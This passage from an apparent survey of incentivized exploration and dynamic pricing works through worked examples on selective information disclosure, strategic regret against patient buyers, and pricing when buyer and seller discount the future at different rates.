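The agents in these models never return, so they have no use for what they learn. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) studies agents who stay and want to learn for their own benefit. These agents do some exploring without being paid, and having more of them greatly reduces the principal's need to offer bonuses.

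### Telling agents less

A principal who knows more than the agents may be able to get them to explore without paying them. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) mentions the navigation app Waze, whose president acknowledged that it sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. The driver's journey then provides the information for others. But if Waze did this too often, drivers would stop following its advice.

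In Kremer and colleagues' model, two actions have fixed but unknown rewards, R₁ and R₂. Action 1's expected reward, μ₁, is initially at least as high as action 2's, μ₂. Agents arrive one at a time, know their place in line, and do not see what happened before. The principal sees the full history, wants to maximize the average reward across agents, and commits to a rule for what to tell each agent. It is enough to consider rules that recommend to each agent an action the agent is willing to take.

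Kremer and colleagues give an example in which R₁ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 5, and R₂ anywhere between −5 and 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first agent takes action 1. If the principal announces the result, the second agent will try action 2 only when R₁ is below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise everyone takes action 1 forever, even though action 2 might be better.

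Now suppose the principal keeps R₁ secret and recommends action 2 to the second agent whenever R₁ is 1 or less. An agent who gets this recommendation infers that R₁ lies between −1 and 1, so its expected value is 0, the same as the expected reward from action 2. The agent is therefore willing to follow the recommendation, and the chance of exploration doubles to one in three.

The third agent is easier to persuade. A recommendation of action 2 can now mean that the second agent tried it and found it better, or that R₁ was too high for the second agent to explore and the third must go first. The third agent can't tell which, and will obey if the possible gain in the first case covers the possible loss in the second. In general, if i is the highest value of R₁ at which an earlier agent would have explored, the principal can raise the limit to j for the current agent as long as

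E[R₂ − R₁, counted only if R₁ ≤ i and R₂ > R₁] ≥ E[R₁ − μ₂, counted only if i < R₁ ≤ j].

The best rule starts with low values of R₁, where giving up action 1 costs least, and raises the limit as fast as this condition allows. With the example's numbers and an unlimited supply of agents, it works out as follows:

| Agent | Highest R₁ at which this agent explores | Chance of being the first to try action 2 |
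|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 3 | 2.46 | 24% |
| 4 | 3.57 | 18% |
| 5 | 4.45 | 15% |
| 6 | 5.00 | 9% |

Kremer and colleagues report a limit of 3.23 for the third agent and have the fourth agent finish the exploration, but their own condition gives the slower schedule above. Either way, the principal soon knows both rewards and can recommend the better action to everyone else. If the number of agents is finite, the principal also stops exploring when R₁ is high enough (above about 4.1 with 100 agents), because testing action 2 isn't worth giving up that reward.

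Kremer and colleagues prove that the total loss relative to the first-best is at most (μ₁ − μ₂)²/α, however many agents there are, where α is the left side of the condition for the third agent, or 0.42 in the example. With T agents, the average loss per agent therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) covers more general bandits and shows how to turn any bandit algorithm into one whose recommendations agents will follow. The conversion multiplies the algorithm's regret, its total shortfall from always choosing the best arm, by at most a constant.

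Hiding an agent's place in line also helps. An agent who thinks every place is equally likely wants the rule with the best average result, as the principal does, so the principal can achieve the first-best. In this respect, the agent behaves as if it cared about everyone who comes later. When agents know roughly where they are, as drivers do when they know it is rush hour, the result falls between the first-best and what the principal can achieve when agents know their exact place. However, hiding places gives agents a reason to try to find out their own.

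The method fails if the reward from action 1 can never fall below the average reward from action 2. If R₁ always lay between 1 and 5, for example, the second agent and everyone after would know that action 1 had the higher expected reward. They would also know that nobody before them had tried action 2, so they could not take a recommendation to choose it as evidence that it had proved better.

Agents may also get information that the principal can't control. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, give the example of a driver who ignores the app's suggestion after hearing a traffic report on the radio. In their model, action 1 has a reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and action 2 has a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each agent has a 50% chance of seeing the full history. A principal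 who knows which agents have seen it can give them their best option and use the others to explore. If the principal doesn't know, and may recommend an action only when every agent would follow the recommendation, nobody tries action 2 when action 1's reward is above 0.4. The loss then grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Chakarov and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that everyone obey. They let the principal send any kind of message and assume only that agents avoid options that are clearly worse, given what they know. In this example, the principal can then get agents to try both actions and keep the average loss close to zero over a long run of agents. But they construct a case with outside information in which no messages work.

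Their approach also doesn't rely on how agents break ties, whereas the fee of exactly 1 in the consume-or-invest example does. Ties matter little in another of their examples, where the principal may recommend the untested action to the second agent with probability up to 1/81 when the first reward is high. If indifferent agents may refuse, the probability only has to be slightly below 1/81.

### What each remedy costs

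The principal can take the choice away from the agent, use money, or withhold information, and which of these loses the least depends on what the principal knows. Always investing loses 0.5 because the principal has to act without the agent's knowledge of the state. In Kremer and colleagues' example, the principal already knows everything the second agent could know. Ordering that agent to try action 2 would therefore waste no information and would achieve the first-best for a large population, but a retailer or a navigation app can't give such orders.

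The principal can use money in both examples. In Kremer and colleagues' example, the principal could announce R₁ and pay the second agent to try action 2. The payment must equal R₁ whenever R₁ is positive, and it averages 2.08. Without it, each agent from the third on would lose 0.35 on average, so the payment is worth its cost if at least six agents follow the second.

Withholding information leads to an even smaller loss in that example, but the principal can't do this in the consume-or-invest example, because the agent has the information. The table compares the losses relative to the first-best. The figures for the two-action example assume a very large number of agents.

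| Remedy | Consume or invest | Kremer and colleagues' two actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.35 for each agent after the second |
| Restrict choices | 0.5 | 0, if the principal can give orders |
| Charge or pay | 0 for a fee that the principal neither values nor regrets, 0.5 for a bonus | 2.08, paid once |
| Withhold information | Not possible | 0.23 in total |

Kremer and colleagues suggest that a principal who can both withhold information and pay should spend the whole budget on the second agent, which leaves the rule unchanged for the other agents. But in the example, perfect exploration would save only 0.23, so a principal who values money as much as rewards should spend less than that.

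The remedies also differ in who bears the burden of exploration. The principal pays for a bonus, which fully compensates the second agent for exploring. Under selective disclosure, the burden falls on the early agents. The principal increases exploration until agents two to five are each just willing to follow the recommendation, so each expects a reward of 2, the same as from taking action 1 with no information. Agents three to five would each expect 2.25 if the principal announced every result. From the seventh agent on, everyone expects 2.6 under selective disclosure.

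## Why an impatient agent can be worth more: learning prices from a buyer

In the consume-or-invest example, the agent's short-sightedness hurt both sides because both wanted the same outcome. But a seller and a buyer want opposite things from a price. The seller wants to learn how much the buyer is willing to pay and then charge that amount, so a buyer who looks ahead has a reason to hide it. Hiding it means turning down good deals today, which a myopic buyer won't do.

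Suppose a buyer values a good at 0.8 in each of two rounds, and the seller searches for this value. The first price is 0.5. If the buyer accepts, the second price is 0.75, and if the buyer rejects, it is 0.25. Accepting both offers gives a buyer with discount factor δ a payoff of 0.3 + 0.05δ. Rejecting the first and accepting the second gives 0.55δ, which is more if δ is above 0.6. The seller therefore earns 1.25 from a buyer whose δ is below 0.6, and only 0.25 from a more patient one.

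### Posted prices and strategic regret

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study this problem over many rounds. Their example is the online ad exchange, where websites auction the chance to show an advertisement to a visitor. Many of these auctions attract only one bidder, so the seller's minimum price works as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may want thousands of views a day, which lets the seller learn from the advertiser's earlier choices.

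The seller first announces and commits to a pricing algorithm. In each of T rounds, the algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 based on past prices and the buyer's past decisions. The buyer, who knows its own value for the good (also between 0 and 1), accepts or rejects the price. Unlike the seller, the buyer discounts future gains, and it chooses the plan that maximizes its total discounted gains against the announced algorithm.

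Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are less patient than websites. Advertisers want to reach people who have just looked at their products, and an ad shown long after a film's release is almost worthless to the studio. But in *Learning in repeated auctions*, Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021) point out that a few intermediaries now bid on behalf of most advertisers, billions of times a day, and need not be myopic.

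How much the seller loses depends on the buyer's effective horizon, the sum of the buyer's discount weights over the T rounds. These papers call it T_γ because they use γ for the buyer's discount factor, written δ here. For δ below 1, the effective horizon approaches 1/(1 − δ) as T grows.

Amin and colleagues measure the seller's performance by strategic regret, which is the revenue from posting the best fixed price in every round to a truthful buyer, minus the algorithm's revenue from a buyer who responds optimally. A truthful buyer accepts any price up to its value. If the buyer's value is always v, the best fixed price is v, and strategic regret is Tv minus the sum of the prices the buyer accepts. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

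### Why ordinary learning algorithms fail

Standard learning algorithms are no-regret in a weaker sense. They earn almost as much as the best fixed price would have earned given the decisions the buyer actually made. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 rejects every price above 0.01. Higher prices then earn nothing, so a standard algorithm settles near 0.01. Its ordinary regret is small, because 0.01 was the best price against that behaviour, but the seller loses almost 0.8 per round. Amin and colleagues note that prices collapse sooner under algorithms that do better on ordinary regret.

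A seller who uses binary search, halving the range of possible values after each answer, is especially easy to mislead. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) observe in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that a single lie can be enough. If a buyer with a value of 1 rejects the first price of 0.5, the seller will never offer a price above 0.5.

The same thing can happen when different bidders arrive on different days. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) describes a seller who sets each day's price at the level that would have earned the most from all past bids. A bidder whose value for the item is below today's price loses nothing by bidding below that value, and any other bidder will bid exactly the price. Both kinds of bid hold later prices down, and the price may drift towards zero.

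### Lowering the price slowly

Amin and colleagues' Monotone algorithm sets prices for a buyer with a fixed value. The price starts at 1. After each rejection, the seller multiplies it by a number β slightly below 1, and once the buyer accepts a price, the seller keeps that price.

A buyer who rejects an acceptable price p loses v − p now and saves (1 − β)p in every later round. In a long relationship, the buyer therefore accepts as soon as

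p ≤ v / [1 + (1 − β)δ/(1 − δ)].

If β is close to 1, the buyer gains little by waiting and accepts a price near v, but the seller goes through more rounds without a sale before the price gets that low. Amin and colleagues set β = √T/(1 + √T), which does not require the seller to know δ. They prove that regret is then at most a constant times T_γ√T.

With T = 10,000, β is 100/101. If the buyer's value is 0.5, the most the seller could earn is 5,000, and the buyer's best response leads to these results:

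| Buyer's δ | Horizon T_γ | Rounds before the buyer accepts | Price accepted | Seller's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70 | 0.498 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 79 | 0.456 | 480 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 310 | 0.046 | 4,557 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 528 | 0.005 | 4,950 |

The seller earns 90% of the possible revenue when δ is 0.9 but only 9% when δ is 0.999. The more patient buyer passes up profitable purchases in 231 more rounds, and in return pays about a tenth of the price for the rest of the relationship.

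Knowing δ helps the seller. In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's algorithm, the seller lowers the price more slowly when the buyer is more patient, using β = 1 − 1/√(T·T_γ). This reduces the regret to 254 when δ is 0.9 and to about 2,360 when δ is 0.999.

### Learning from changing values

The buyer's value may also vary from round to round. Amin and colleagues' Phased algorithm covers the case where the values come from a fixed distribution that only the buyer knows. The seller chooses among a finite set of prices and divides the relationship into phases, each twice as long as the one before. In a phase of length L, the seller first tries each price for about L^α rounds, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the seller picks. For the rest of the phase, the seller posts the price that earned the most in those trials.

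The buyer has no reason to lie after the trials, because the seller ignores those later decisions. Lying during the trials can lower the price for the rest of the phase, but the buyer has to lie in many trials to benefit. Adding trials therefore increases what the buyer must give up to lie, and it also improves the seller's estimates. This method requires that the chance that the buyer's value exceeds a price change smoothly with the price. Otherwise, two nearly equal prices could earn the seller very different amounts, and the buyer could hide the difference while giving up almost nothing.

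The regret is Õ(T^α + T_γ^(1/α)), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. A larger α increases the cost of the trials but reduces the damage from lies. If T_γ = T^c, the best choice is α = √c, and regret grows roughly as T^√c. In the example with 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.9 corresponds to c = ¼, so regret would grow roughly as the square root of T if T_γ grew as T^¼. With δ = 0.999, c is about ¾ and the exponent rises to 0.87.

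### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

Amin and colleagues also prove that for every pricing algorithm, there is some value at which strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. In the usual notation, regret is Ω(T_γ), or at least a constant times T_γ. The proof turns the repeated sale into a single sale:

1. Take any pricing algorithm. For each possible value b, record the prices and decisions that result when a buyer with that value responds optimally.
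2. Now hold a one-shot sale in which the buyer states a value b. The seller picks one round at random from the record for b, with probability δ^(t−1)/T_γ for round t, and carries out that round's price and decision.
3. The buyer's expected gain from stating b equals its discounted gain from imitating a buyer with value b, divided by T_γ. Imitation can't beat the buyer's own best plan, so it does best to state its true value.
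4. In any one-shot sale with this property, there is some value at which the seller earns at least 1/12 less than the value.
5. The regret in the repeated sale is at least T_γ times this one-shot loss.

The last step needs care because a buyer may accept a bad price early to get better ones later. Amin and colleagues show that an optimal buyer's total gain without discounting is at least as large as the discounted total. The seller's full loss is therefore at least as large as the loss weighted by the buyer's discount factors.

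The fraction 1/12 is cautious, and the true one is 1/e, or about 0.37. A seller can limit the loss to 0.37 by drawing a random price between 0.37 and 1, with probability density 1/p at price p. A buyer with a value v above 0.37 then pays v − 0.37 on average, so the seller loses 0.37 for every such v. No one-shot sale can guarantee a smaller loss. Suppose values are spread so that every fixed price from 0.37 to 1 earns 0.37 on average. The average value is then 0.74, but no sale can earn more than the best fixed price, so the average loss is at least 0.37. The same five steps therefore give a minimum loss of 0.37T_γ. In the example with 10,000 rounds, this minimum is 3.7 when δ is 0.9 and 368 when δ is 0.999, each for the value least favourable to the seller.

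When the buyer does not discount, T_γ = T, so regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. Drawing a new random price in every round loses at most 0.37T, and no learning algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss. Amin and colleagues point out that a seller who posts random prices and ignores the buyer's answers gets honest ones, and would soon know the buyer's values. But a patient buyer will start to lie if the seller's algorithm uses those answers.

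### From √T to log log T

Monotone's regret of 480 at δ = 0.9 is far above the minimum of 3.7, and later work closed most of this gap. Mohri and Muñoz Medina first showed that no algorithm that starts at 1 and only lowers its price can do better than order √T, even against a truthful buyer, because small steps waste rounds before the price reaches the buyer's value and large steps can take the price well below it.

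They turned instead to a fast search that Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton had designed for truthful buyers in 2003. A rejected price costs the seller a whole sale, while an accepted price costs only the difference between v and the price, so the search is designed to keep rejections few. It raises the price in steps until the buyer rejects, then returns to the last accepted price and continues with much smaller steps. The number of rejections grows as log log T, which, with logarithms to base 2, is only 3.7 for 10,000 rounds and 4.9 for a billion.

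To discourage a strategic buyer from misrepresenting their value, Mohri and Muñoz Medina repeat each rejected price for r rounds, so a buyer who wants a lower price must forgo r purchases. When the buyer's value is 0.5 and δ = 0.9, their formula guarantees regret of at most 226 over 10,000 rounds, with r = 79. When δ = 0.999, the required penalties would last longer than the relationship, and the guarantee is worthless.

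Alexey Drutsa's *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017) gives an algorithm with regret Θ(log log T) for a fixed δ below 1, the best possible order for a posted-price algorithm. The seller does not know how many rounds there will be. If such a seller treats rejections as final, it suffers linear regret for some values, even with penalty rounds, because the buyer may have rejected a price below its value. Drutsa's algorithm therefore never goes below a price the buyer has accepted, but it may later go above one the buyer has rejected. Such reversals could confuse a buyer, so *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) gives another version that never lowers its price and has the same rate.

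So regret grows as log log T for every δ below 1, but linearly at δ = 1. This jump occurs because these results hold δ fixed while T goes to infinity. Over a given number of rounds, regret changes gradually as δ approaches 1. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.9999, the buyer's horizon is 6,321 rounds, so the minimum regret is 63% of what it would be with no discounting.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) uses delay instead of penalties. If the seller waits D rounds before acting on an answer, a lie can gain the buyer at most δ^D/(1 − δ). To keep this gain below 0.01, the seller must wait 66 rounds when δ is 0.9, but about 11,500 when δ is 0.999. While waiting, the seller posts a price safely below the buyer's value, so most of these rounds still bring in revenue. When values vary at random, the regret is Õ(√T + T_γ), so the buyer's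 patience adds a separate term instead of multiplying the regret from learning.

### Menus and the best current bound

Zuo's *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* removes the log log T term by letting the buyer choose from a menu. Suppose the buyer can choose any probability a of receiving the good, at a price of a²/2. A myopic buyer with value v maximizes va − a²/2 by choosing a = v, which reveals its value exactly. A buyer with a value of 0.8 would choose an 80% chance and pay 0.32. The seller can then charge 0.8 in every later round, so its total regret is 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48, however many rounds there are.

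A patient buyer would choose a smaller a to get a low price later, so Zuo uses a more cautious menu with two options. Suppose the seller knows that v lies between 0.375 and 1. The buyer can pay 0.57 to get the good for certain, or 0.14 for a 37.5% chance of getting it. A buyer who considers only the current round prefers the first option if v is above the midpoint, 0.6875. The seller keeps the menu unchanged for a whole phase and ends all sales if the buyer switches options. To mislead the seller, the buyer would have to choose the worse option throughout the phase. The seller earns some revenue even from the cheaper option, unlike from a single price that the buyer rejects.

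The table shows how the guarantees for a buyer with a fixed value have improved:

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Monotone prices (Amin and colleagues) | O(T_γ√T) |
| Fast search with penalties (Mohri and Muñoz Medina) | O(T_γ log T log log T) |
| Revising rejected prices (Drutsa) | O(T_γ log T_γ log log T) |
| Delayed reactions (Haghtalab and colleagues) | O(log T + T_γ log T_γ) |
| Two-option menus (Zuo) | O(T_γ) |
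| Minimum for any of these methods | Ω(T_γ) |

Zuo's result settles the question up to a constant factor for a single buyer with a fixed value and a constant δ. Zuo also proves that asking the buyer to report its value directly gives the seller no advantage over a well-designed series of menus, provided the buyer may leave at any time and the seller never pays the buyer. The loss of order T_γ therefore comes from the buyer's patience, and the seller can't remove it by asking about the value in a different way.

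### Several bidders

With several bidders, a bid can also change what rivals do later. Huang and colleagues let bidders' values change from day to day. They set some prices at random, so a bidder who lies by a large amount always risks missing a good purchase or making a bad one. They also limit how much any one bid can affect later prices, using techniques from differential privacy, the study of how to release statistics without revealing much about any individual. With one bidder a day, regret is about T^(3/4) if bidders discount enough or if each appears on only a small share of the days. A bidder who seldom returns has little to gain from lower prices later, even if δ is 1.

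When the same bidders compete in every round and their values are fixed, the seller can deal with them one at a time. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) does this by setting a minimum price of 1/(1 − δ) for all but one bidder in each round. The others won't pay that price, because even free goods forever would be worth no more to them. The seller can then learn each bidder's value almost as if there were no rivals, and regret is again O(log log T).

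Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, consider recurring buyers whose values may change arbitrarily along with the features of the goods. For any fixed ε above zero, their algorithm reduces average regret per round to the order of ε in every equilibrium among the buyers. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee in time polynomial in 1/ε, even if every buyer is honest.

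### What if the seller doesn't try to learn?

A buyer's patience doesn't hurt a seller who can commit to a fixed price, regardless of what the buyer reveals. Every buyer then does best to accept whenever its value is at least the price, whatever its δ. In the opening example, posting 0.5 in both rounds earns 1 from the buyer with a value of 0.8, however patient it is. In *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025), the seller can't commit, and a market with mostly sophisticated buyers brings in less revenue than one with mostly naive buyers.

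A seller who knows how values are distributed can also choose the fixed price well. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-standing result it calls the No Learning Theorem. If a patient, strategic buyer's value never changes and the seller knows the distribution it came from, no changing price path earns more than repeating the best one-round price forever. Such a seller doesn't need to learn from the buyer, and the buyer can't mislead them.

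But the seller still earns less than it could from a myopic buyer. Suppose all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The best fixed price is 0.5, which half of buyers accept. Over 10,000 rounds, the seller earns an average of 2,500 from a patient buyer. With a myopic buyer, the seller can use the a²/2 menu once and then charge the buyer's exact value, which earns almost 5,000 on average. Knowing the distribution protects the seller from manipulation, but the seller still misses the extra revenue of almost 2,500 it could earn by learning the buyer's value. If the buyer is less patient than the seller but not myopic, the best price path depends on how much their patience differs.

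The No Learning Theorem is also specific to pricing. Albert and colleagues study a wider class of repeated games in which a leader, such as a security agency, commits to a policy and a follower with private information, such as an attacker, responds. Both discount the future equally, and the follower is fully strategic. In randomly generated games, the probability that the leader can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. A patient follower can still try to mislead the leader, but the leader usually still benefits from learning, unlike a seller setting a price.

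## Selling when buyer and seller discount at different rates

Most sellers in the previous section did not discount, so no buyer could be more patient than they were. When a patient buyer was costly to the seller, the cause could have been either the buyer's patience itself or the buyer being as patient as the seller. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, separate these explanations by giving each side its own discount factor.

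Their seller commits to a pricing algorithm and posts a price in each round to a single buyer, who accepts or refuses. The buyer's value v never changes. The seller does not know v but knows how likely each value is, and wants the highest average revenue. Amin and colleagues' seller did not know these likelihoods and used strategic regret to guard against the worst case.

This section uses one example throughout. There are two rounds, and the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's discount factor, δ_S, is ½, so the seller counts a dollar received in round two as half a dollar. Only the buyer's discount factor, δ, varies.

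### Equal patience

In a single sale at price p, the seller earns p if the buyer's value is at least p. The average revenue is therefore

H(p) = p × (the chance that v ≥ p).

Myerson's price, p*, is the price that maximizes H. The name comes from Roger Myerson's 1981 work on optimal auctions. In the example, H(p) = p(1 − p), so p* is 0.5 and H(p*) is 0.25.

A seller who posts p* in every round earns S × H(p*), where S = 1 + δ_S + δ_S² + … is the sum of the seller's weights on all the rounds. In the example, S is 1.5 and the seller earns 0.375, however patient the buyer is.

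If δ equals δ_S, no pricing algorithm earns more than this. The result is the No Learning Theorem of the previous section, and Zuo notes that economists also know it as "false dynamics". The proof divides everything the buyer might purchase into slices and shows that each slice has the same best price:

1. Take any pricing algorithm. Each plan of accepting and refusing gives the buyer some discounted quantity of goods, q, for a discounted payment, r. A buyer with value v picks the plan with the highest qv − r.
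2. On a graph with v along the bottom, each plan is a straight line with slope q, and the buyer's best payoff follows whichever line is highest. Buyers with higher values therefore choose plans with larger quantities.
3. Suppose that buyers switch from quantity q to a larger quantity q′ when their value reaches w. A buyer with value w finds the two plans equally good, so the second plan must cost exactly w(q′ − q) more. Everyone with a higher value also pays this extra amount.
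4. The slice q′ − q therefore brings in w(q′ − q) times the chance that v ≥ w, which is (q′ − q)H(w).
5. No slice can earn more than H(p*) per unit, and all the slices together cannot exceed S. The seller therefore earns at most S × H(p*), which is what the constant price earns.

The proof relies on equal discounting because it uses r both for what the buyer gives up and for what the seller receives. If the two discount at different rates, they assign different present values to the same stream of payments, so the timing of those payments starts to matter.

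### A more patient buyer and the "big deal"

Let B = 1 + δ + δ² + … be the buyer's effective horizon. Vanunts and Drutsa's "big deal" sets the first-round price at B × p* and gives a buyer who pays it every later unit for free. In the version in their 2019 conference paper, *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Different Patience of the Seller*, a buyer who refuses is offered the price p* in each remaining round.

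Accepting the deal is worth B(v − p*) to the buyer. Refusing it and buying in every later round is worth (B − 1)(v − p*), and buying nothing is worth 0. The buyer therefore accepts when v is above p*, and otherwise never buys. All the revenue arrives in round one, which the seller doesn't discount, so the seller earns B × H(p*).

With equal discounting, B equals S and the big deal earns the same as the constant price. If the buyer is more patient, B is larger than S and the big deal earns more. No other algorithm can earn more than the big deal, because a less patient seller gives every payment at most the weight that the buyer gives it. The seller's revenue therefore can't exceed the value of the same payments at the buyer's discount factor, which the five steps above show is at most B × H(p*).

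In the example, a buyer with δ = 1 has B = 2, so the first price is 1. Buyers with values of at least 0.5 pay it, and the seller earns 0.5 instead of 0.375. These buyers are no worse off than at a constant price of 0.5, because they don't discount and so are equally happy to pay 1 at the start or 0.5 twice. The seller values those two payments of 0.5 at only 0.75. The seller learns no more about the buyer than before, and the whole gain comes from receiving the money sooner.

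If the relationship never ends, the big deal earns the seller (1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ) times as much as the constant price. This doubles revenue when δ_S is 0.8 and δ is 0.9. For fixed δ_S, both the ratio and the first price grow without limit as δ approaches 1. With δ = 0.99 and p* = 0.5, the buyer would have to pay 50 upfront for a good worth at most 1 in each round, which would require the cash and a great deal of trust in the seller.

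The seller's gain from the big deal may also come from the buyer's mistake. In their later paper, Vanunts and Drutsa interpret each discount factor as that side's estimate of the chance that the relationship will continue. They describe an advertising platform that follows a user from page to page and sells the space on the user's screen until the user leaves. The platform may have information about the user that the advertiser lacks, so the two may disagree about how long the user will stay. Suppose the platform correctly puts the chance of another round at 0.8, while the advertiser believes it is 0.9. The advertiser expects ten rounds and pays 5 for them, but will get five on average. If each round is worth 0.6 to the advertiser, those five are worth only 3. By contrast, a buyer who really is more patient does no worse than under the constant price.

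### A less patient buyer

If the buyer is less patient than the seller, the seller prefers to be paid later. But the seller can't reverse the big deal by giving the goods away first and charging for them all in the last round, because the buyer would take the free goods and then refuse to pay. Instead, the seller has to make smaller price changes that depend on what the buyer's answers reveal.

The seller learns the most from a myopic buyer's answers, because such a buyer accepts a first price p exactly when their value v is at least p.

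- If the buyer accepts, v lies between p and 1. As long as p is at least 0.5, the best second price is p again, because a higher price would lose too many sales.
- If the buyer refuses, v lies between 0 and p. The best second price is then p/2, which half of these buyers accept.

A buyer who accepts pays p twice, and the seller counts the second payment at half. The average revenue is

(1 − p)(p + ½p) + ½(p/2)(p/2) = 1.5p − 1.375p².

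The seller earns the most at p = 6/11, or about 0.545. A buyer who buys at that price is offered it again, and a buyer who refuses is then offered 3/11. The seller earns 9/22, or about 0.409, compared with 0.375 from the constant price.

That is the most a seller can earn from a myopic buyer by posting prices, but a menu earns slightly more. If the seller offers Zuo's a²/2 menu in round one and charges v in round two, the average revenue is 1/6 + ½(½) = 5/12, or about 0.417.

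A buyer with some patience is harder to read, because it may refuse a good price to get a better one. Let w₁ be the second price after a refusal, and let w₂ be the lowest value at which the buyer accepts the first price. The best second price after a purchase is also w₂. A buyer with exactly this value must be indifferent between buying now and waiting for the discount, which means w₂ − p = δ(w₂ − w₁). The first price must therefore be

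p = (1 − δ)w₂ + δw₁.

Adding up what each group of buyers pays gives an average revenue of

δ_S·w₁(1 − w₁) + (1 − w₂)[(1 + δ_S − δ)w₂ − (δ_S − δ)w₁].

If the two discount factors are equal, this reduces to δ_S·H(w₁) + H(w₂), so the optimum is w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and the seller again charges a constant price. If δ = 0 and δ_S = ½, the formula gives the myopic buyer's prices of 6/11 and 3/11. If δ = 0.25 and δ_S is still ½, the optimum is w₁ = 5/13 and w₂ = 7/13. The seller opens at 0.5, then charges 0.538 after a purchase or 0.385 after a refusal, and earns 5/13 (about 0.385).

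A buyer with a value of 0.52 will refuse that opening price of 0.5. Accepting would gain the buyer 0.02, while waiting for a price of 0.385 is worth 0.034 after discounting. The seller can infer from the refusal only that the buyer's value is below 0.538, so it learns less than it would from a myopic buyer's refusal.

### Why the number of variables explodes

With more rounds, the seller has to choose a price for every possible history of answers. There is one price for round one, two for round two, four for round three and so on, for a total of 2^T − 1 prices over T rounds. Ten rounds require 1,023 prices, and twenty require more than a million.

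The number of prices is one difficulty. Another is that a small change in one price can make some buyers switch to a different plan for when to accept and refuse, which changes the formula for revenue. Vanunts and Drutsa observe that in this form, the problem can be solved numerically only by brute force. They turn it into a smoother one in three steps.

First, they show that the seller loses nothing by making every plan the best choice for a buyer with some value. If nobody would choose a plan, the seller lowers the price of its last unit until the plan just becomes attractive to someone. To keep the buyer's other plans equally attractive, the seller raises prices in the rounds after that unit is bought. These changes move payments to later rounds at the buyer's discount rate. The seller values later payments more than the buyer does, so revenue cannot fall.

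Second, they rank the 2^T plans by the discounted quantity each one buys. As v rises, the buyer moves up this list one plan at a time, switching at the thresholds w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w_k, where k = 2^T − 1. Once the seller has chosen these thresholds, all the prices follow from simple linear equations like the one for p above.

Third, they write the average revenue in terms of the thresholds. If F(w) is the chance that the buyer's value is below w, the revenue is the sum, over every pair of thresholds i and j, of

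(1 − F(w_i)) × ξ_ij × w_j.

The numbers ξ_ij depend only on the two discount factors. The expression is a many-variable version of H(p), and standard methods can find its maximum. When the discount factors are equal, the terms that link different thresholds vanish, leaving a weighted sum of H(w₁), H(w₂) and so on, which is highest when every threshold equals p*.

### What the best prices look like

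Vanunts and Drutsa solved the problem numerically for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one set of runs, they fixed the seller's discount factor at 0.8 and varied the buyer's. In another, they fixed the buyer's at 0.2 and varied the seller's. In both sets, the best algorithm earned more than the constant price whenever the buyer was less patient than the seller, and its prices approached 0.5 as the two discount factors got closer. Other distributions gave similar results.

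With two rounds, the best prices are always consistent, meaning that the seller never goes below a price the buyer has accepted or above one the buyer has refused. With three rounds, this can fail. When the seller's discount factor is 0.8 and the buyer's is above about 0.54, a buyer who refuses the first price and accepts the second then faces a third price higher than the first. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.6, for example, the formula gives these prices:

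| Buyer's answers so far | Next price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.435 |
| Accepted the first price | 0.571 in both remaining rounds |
| Refused the first price | 0.416 |
| Refused, then accepted | 0.452 |
| Refused twice | 0.391 |

The seller can reasonably ask 0.452 of a buyer who has refused 0.435, because accepting 0.435 would have raised the price to 0.571 from then on. Buyers therefore refuse the first price if their value is below 0.571. A buyer with a value of 0.5 does best to refuse 0.435 and then buy at 0.416 and again at 0.452. The three-round scheme earns about 3% more than a constant price of 0.5.

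The gains are larger in long relationships, where the seller has more time to use what it learns from the buyer's first answers. Computing every price is impossible in such relationships, so Vanunts and Drutsa let the price change only in the first few rounds and keep it constant afterwards. With discount factors of 0.9 for the seller and 0.2 for the buyer, and no final round, the best scheme with a single price change starts at 0.57, then charges 0.65 forever if the buyer accepts or 0.33 forever if the buyer refuses. It earns 28% more than the constant price. With discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, the gain is 16%. Allowing more changes raises revenue further, but the extra gains soon become small.

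The gain is largest when the seller doesn't discount at all. For any fixed δ below 1, Drutsa's earlier algorithm eventually learns the buyer's value, and the revenue lost in learning it is negligible over a long enough relationship. The seller's average revenue per round then approaches the average value, 0.5, which is twice the 0.25 earned with a constant price.

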